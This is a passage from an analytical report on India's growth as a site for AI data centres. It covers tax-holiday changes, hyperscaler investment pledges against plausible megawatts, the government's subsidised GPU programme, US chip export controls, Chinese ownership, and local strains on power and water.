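Under the first version of the scheme, the government had to approve each foreign company and each data centre individually, and the Indian operator had to own its site. *Rewiring digital nexus* (Vasudevan, Bhardwaj and Manaktala, 2026) concluded in May that this version left several questions open. In August, Parliament dropped the individual approvals and let operators lease their sites (PRS Legislative Research, *The Taxation and Other Laws (Amendment) Bill, 2026*). The president assented to the changes on 17 August (Outlook Business, *Amendment to Taxation Act, Payment and Settlement Systems Act get President's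 assent*). The industry body Nasscom had argued that a company's tax position should depend on whether it met the conditions, not on which company in a group appeared in an approval (Prokerala, *Tax amendment bill a positive step for data centre ecosystem*, 2026). The government can still add conditions by rule.

### Pledges and working megawatts

Estimates of India's existing capacity vary. Takshashila Institution's *Building India's Data Centres* (2025) gives 1.2 GW for April 2025, BOOM gives 1.5 GW for 2025, Outlook Business 1.7 GW and Rajshekhar 2.2 GW. Different dates and definitions probably explain much of the difference.

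Only a small part of India's 1.2 GW of data-centre capacity was for AI. Takshashila Institution lists Yotta's Shakti Cloud, at 5.8 MW, as the largest data centre in India in June 2025. That figure probably covers AI servers alone, because Shakti Cloud is an AI service and the average Indian data centre is larger, at about 9 MW (1.2 GW divided among the 130 or so sites in Rao's count). If so, India's largest AI cluster could run about 4,200 H100s, a third of what would fit in the 18 MW that Megaspeed's Malaysian unit leased in Johor.

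| Company | Pledge | Planned capacity | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, with Adani | $15bn, 2026–30 | 1 GW announced, 2.5 GW in later plans | Land and power licence granted |
| Microsoft | $17.5bn over four years | Not given | No breakdown by site |
| Amazon | $35bn by 2030 | Not given | $15.3bn tied to Hyderabad and Mumbai |
| Reliance | About $107bn over seven years | 3 GW at Jamnagar, 1 GW near Visakhapatnam | First 120 MW due in the second half of the year |
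| Adani | $100bn by 2035 | Includes work for Google | About 17 MW running in 2025 |

**Google.** The company announced its Visakhapatnam project in October 2025 with AdaniConneX, Adani's data-centre joint venture. Its $15 billion would not fill a gigawatt with current AI servers. Using $30 million per MW for the hardware and KPMG's $6.5 million for the building, it would pay for

$15,000 million ÷ $36.5 million ≈ 410 MW

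or 500 MW if Adani paid for the buildings. By August 2026 the plan had grown to 2.5 GW on three sites, according to Rajshekhar. Equipping all of that would cost about $91 billion, six times the pledge. Google will therefore have to spend far more, take much longer than five years, or leave much of the space to others.

Neither Microsoft nor Amazon has tied its pledge to a number of megawatts. Microsoft's money is for cloud and AI infrastructure, but Amazon's $35 billion covers the expansion of its whole Indian business. Baxi links $7 billion of Amazon's pledge to Hyderabad and $8.3 billion to the Mumbai region. If Microsoft spent its entire pledge on AI sites and Amazon spent only that $15.3 billion, together they could equip about 900 MW. Google's 410 MW would bring the total to about 1.3 GW, which would nearly double India's 2025 capacity by the end of the decade. ICICI Securities counts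 $80.5 billion from the three companies, $13 billion more than the pledges in the table, presumably because it includes other announcements.

**Reliance**'s chairman, Mukesh Ambani, has pledged Rs 10 trillion for AI computing. At the same costs, that could build and equip about 2.9 GW, close to the 3 GW planned at Jamnagar. Outside estimates in 2025 put the cost of the Jamnagar project at only $20 billion to $30 billion, which would cover the buildings and a fraction of the servers. The investment site Multibagg AI reports that Reliance expected the first 120 MW in the second half of 2026.

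Baxi reports that in June 2026 Meta agreed to lease a 168 MW AI facility that Reliance will build in Jamnagar. Servers for that much capacity would cost about $5 billion. Meta can bring them in without a US licence. Because it is an American company, it would not need a country licence even if BIS added India to its list.

Adani's $100 billion pledge is the least certain of the five because it runs to 2035 and includes renewable power. AdaniConneX had 1% of India's 1.7 GW of data-centre capacity in 2025, or about 17 MW. Adani's strength is in energy and land, and it already generates and transmits electricity. Rajshekhar finds that foreign companies have mostly chosen partners like Adani and Reliance over established data-centre operators because these partners can secure land, water and power for very large sites.

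The government counted $70 billion of data-centre investment under way in February 2026 and another $90 billion announced. An executive at a Delhi AI company told Rajshekhar that firms announce 100 MW, "but what they are building is 10MW", and wait for demand before adding more. This is one person's impression. Forecasts of capacity in 2030 are also uncertain, ranging from about 6.5 GW, from the research institute CEEW, to the 17 GW that Takshashila Institution attributes to the brokerage Jefferies, but Outlook Business gives Jefferies' forecast as 8 GW.

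### Subsidised chips and private campuses

The Indian government has a programme, the IndiaAI Mission, to make AI computing cheaper. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the technology minister, said AI "must not become exclusive". Start-ups, researchers and public institutions can use a shared facility of more than 38,000 GPUs without buying any, according to Roy. Private companies, including Yotta, Tata Communications and E2E Networks, supply the computing.

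At 1.4 kW per chip, 38,000 GPUs would draw about 53 MW, less than a third of Meta's lease at Jamnagar. The mission's total budget, which also pays for other work, is about $1.13 billion. Rao puts spending at Rs 8 billion in the 2025–26 financial year and the next year's allocation at Rs 10 billion. These two sums are only 17% of the total budget, so money does not seem to have been the main limit.

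The programme serves different users from the private campuses. A university that wants to train a model in an Indian language can apply for the shared GPUs. Meta's servers at Jamnagar will run Meta's own workloads, and local start-ups have no right to use them. Indian companies could buy cloud services from Google's Visakhapatnam site, but at Google's prices and on its terms. The tax holiday also encourages foreign cloud companies to use Indian sites to serve customers abroad.

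The programme also depends more on India's export status than the American projects do, because its suppliers are mostly Indian companies. If all 38,000 GPUs were H100s, they would have used about 76% of India's allocation under the Diffusion Rule. India could have obtained more than its allocation only by requesting it.

### Did the lack of curbs cause the growth?

American cloud companies began expanding in India in the late 2010s, several years before the first chip controls, so India's exempt status in 2023 cannot have started the growth. The Lowy Institute calls the 2025 announcements an extension of that earlier expansion. The exemption did not bring the largest projects quickly either, since Google, Microsoft and Amazon made their big pledges about two years after the 2023 rule.

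The end of the Diffusion Rule is a better candidate. Under its 7% limit, a US company would have needed a fleet equal to more than ten million H100s to put a gigawatt of them in India. By the estimate cited earlier, the main American cloud companies had about 16 million H100-equivalents between them, so Google alone might not have had enough. BIS dropped the rule in May 2025. Google's Indian project was first reported that August at $6 billion and had grown to $15 billion by October. But Google and its rivals were raising their spending everywhere that year, so the timing is only weak evidence that the rule's end led to the project.

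The tax holiday came too late to explain those pledges, unless the companies expected it. Google announced its project four months before the budget and Microsoft two months before it. The holiday may have more influence on how much of the promised money they spend.

American companies were also willing to build in the UAE while they still needed licences there, so a licence requirement might have delayed their Indian projects but probably would not have stopped them. It would have mattered more to an Indian company such as Yotta, which buys chips for itself and has no American parent. The lack of curbs allowed India's growth to continue, but demand, shortages elsewhere and the terms on offer explain more of it.

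### Chinese owners and Chinese customers

In April 2020 India began requiring government approval for investment from countries that share a land border with it, including China. It banned TikTok two months later. The investment rule came before the US chip controls and was unrelated to them, but it made India a difficult place for Chinese data-centre companies just as they were looking abroad.

Outlook Business names nine operators, none of them Chinese, that together hold 99% of India's capacity, led by Japan's NTT, India's Sify and Singapore's ST Telemedia. In Malaysia and Thailand, by contrast, Garcia Herrero linked more than 45% of capacity to Chinese owners or tenants. Data-centre operators in India are therefore less likely to lose their main tenant because of the US remote-access rule.

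It is harder to say how much the limits on investment explain this. They apply to Chinese companies that want to buy or build, but a Chinese firm can rent chips from an Indian operator without investing anything. Such customers may also have stayed away because India had few large AI clusters to rent, while Johor had spare power, a location next to Singapore and Chinese operators who already knew the tenants. Nobody publishes a list of tenants in India either, so its low exposure is an inference from who owns the buildings.

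The August tax change could slightly weaken India's position because the government no longer has to approve each foreign cloud company for the tax holiday. It could have used that approval to exclude Chinese companies. It could still regain some control through the conditions it sets by rule.

### Power, water, jobs and subsidies

India should have enough electricity in total. It has about 520 GW of generating capacity and expects 777 GW by 2030. Even the power ministry's highest estimate of data-centre demand, 26.3 GW in 2031–32, is 3.4% of the 2030 figure. Delivering a steady gigawatt to one place is harder. The Bangalore executive said the grid could support many 100 MW sites, but that a 1 GW site would require work on the grid.

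Rajshekhar's main objection is that other customers may have to cover the cost if a state gives data centres a discount and builds new lines for them. Telangana has promised to spare data centres from power cuts, so other users will bear the shortages. Supporters reply that many Indian power plants run below capacity and struggle to find buyers, and that data centres are customers who can pay. A senior executive in battery storage told Rajshekhar that power companies were happy with the boom for this reason. The environmental effect depends on which plants supply the data centres, since idle coal and gas plants are available as well as solar farms. Maharashtra has already cut its clean-energy requirement for data centres to 51%.

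Water is scarcer, and shortages are local. WRI India research, cited by BOOM, found that more than half of the country's data centres are in water-stressed regions. Visakhapatnam runs short of water every summer, and in June 2026 the lakes that supply Mumbai fell below 7% of capacity. CEEW estimates that India's data centres used about 150 billion litres in 2025 and expects the figure to more than double by 2030.

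CEEW's estimate looks high compared with AMRO's for Malaysia. Spread over 1.5 GW, it comes to about 27 million litres a day per 100 MW, more than six times AMRO's 4.2 million. A hotter climate and older cooling systems are unlikely to explain such a gap. CEEW may be including water used to generate the electricity, which a data centre in Visakhapatnam would not take from the city's supply.

The government tried to calm fears about water supplies in September 2026, according to Business Standard's *Govt assuages concerns over impact on water supplies amid data centre surge* (2026). At Jamnagar, Reliance plans to cool Meta's servers with desalinated seawater. At Visakhapatnam, the state will have to invest in a canal to bring water from the Godavari river. The Human Rights Forum, an Indian campaign group, calls the Google project a "looming environmental and economic disaster". BOOM reports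 that the authorities put the project in a category that avoids compulsory public hearings and published no assessment of its combined environmental impact.

Google's project is supposed to create 188,000 jobs. Data centres employ so few permanent staff that almost all of these jobs must be in construction, at suppliers or in the wider economy. Even if the three sites employed 1,000 people permanently, Andhra Pradesh's incentives would come to $2.4 million per permanent job.

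Equipment offers a stronger case for local benefit. Prateek Nigudkar, a fund manager, told AFP that Indian manufacturers already supply the switchgear, transformers, cables and cooling that every data centre needs. Tabla (2026), which carried the report, adds that the cable maker Sterlite won a $1.1 billion order from a US hyperscaler. Malaysia imports most of this equipment. But servers cost several times as much as the building and its fittings, and India still has to import their chips.

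The tax holiday has annoyed Indian companies, which do not qualify for it. E.A.S. Sarma, formerly the top civil servant in the power ministry, called it discriminatory and warned that it would stifle Indian AI. Vaishnaw answered complaints from Yotta and ESDS, another Indian operator, by promising equal treatment (Outlook Business' *Domestic Data Centres to Get Same Tax Benefits as Foreign Firms*). He has a point about data centre operators, because India taxes them whether their owners are Indian or American. But India does not treat cloud companies equally. If Yotta and Microsoft both serve a customer in Tokyo from Mumbai, Yotta owes Indian tax on its profit and Microsoft does not.

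### Have projects moved from South-East Asia?

Indian newspapers quickly described the November 2026 rule as an opportunity. Patrika, drawing on the *Economic Times*, suggested that Ambani and Gautam Adani, who runs the Adani Group, could gain from restrictions on South-East Asia if their projects followed US security rules. It named no project that had moved. Three weeks is too short to find a new site anyway, let alone build on it.

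The rule gives some companies a reason to consider India. A Singaporean cloud company with only Japanese and Australian customers now needs a country licence to add chips in Johor, but not in Mumbai. But India is further from users in Singapore, and the Lowy Institute points out that different authorities there handle environmental clearance, land and grid connections. An American company has less reason to move because it needs no country licence in Malaysia. Moving would not help a company with Chinese customers, because the end-use requirement applies in both countries.

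India may also have trouble filling its data centres. Patrika reports that Indian companies do not yet want enough AI computing to use all the available capacity, and the Bangalore executive told Rajshekhar that the government was the biggest user of AI data centres. Customers leaving Johor could use some of the spare capacity. Any early move is likely to appear as server orders for existing halls in Mumbai or Chennai, long before the new campuses at Jamnagar and Visakhapatnam are finished.
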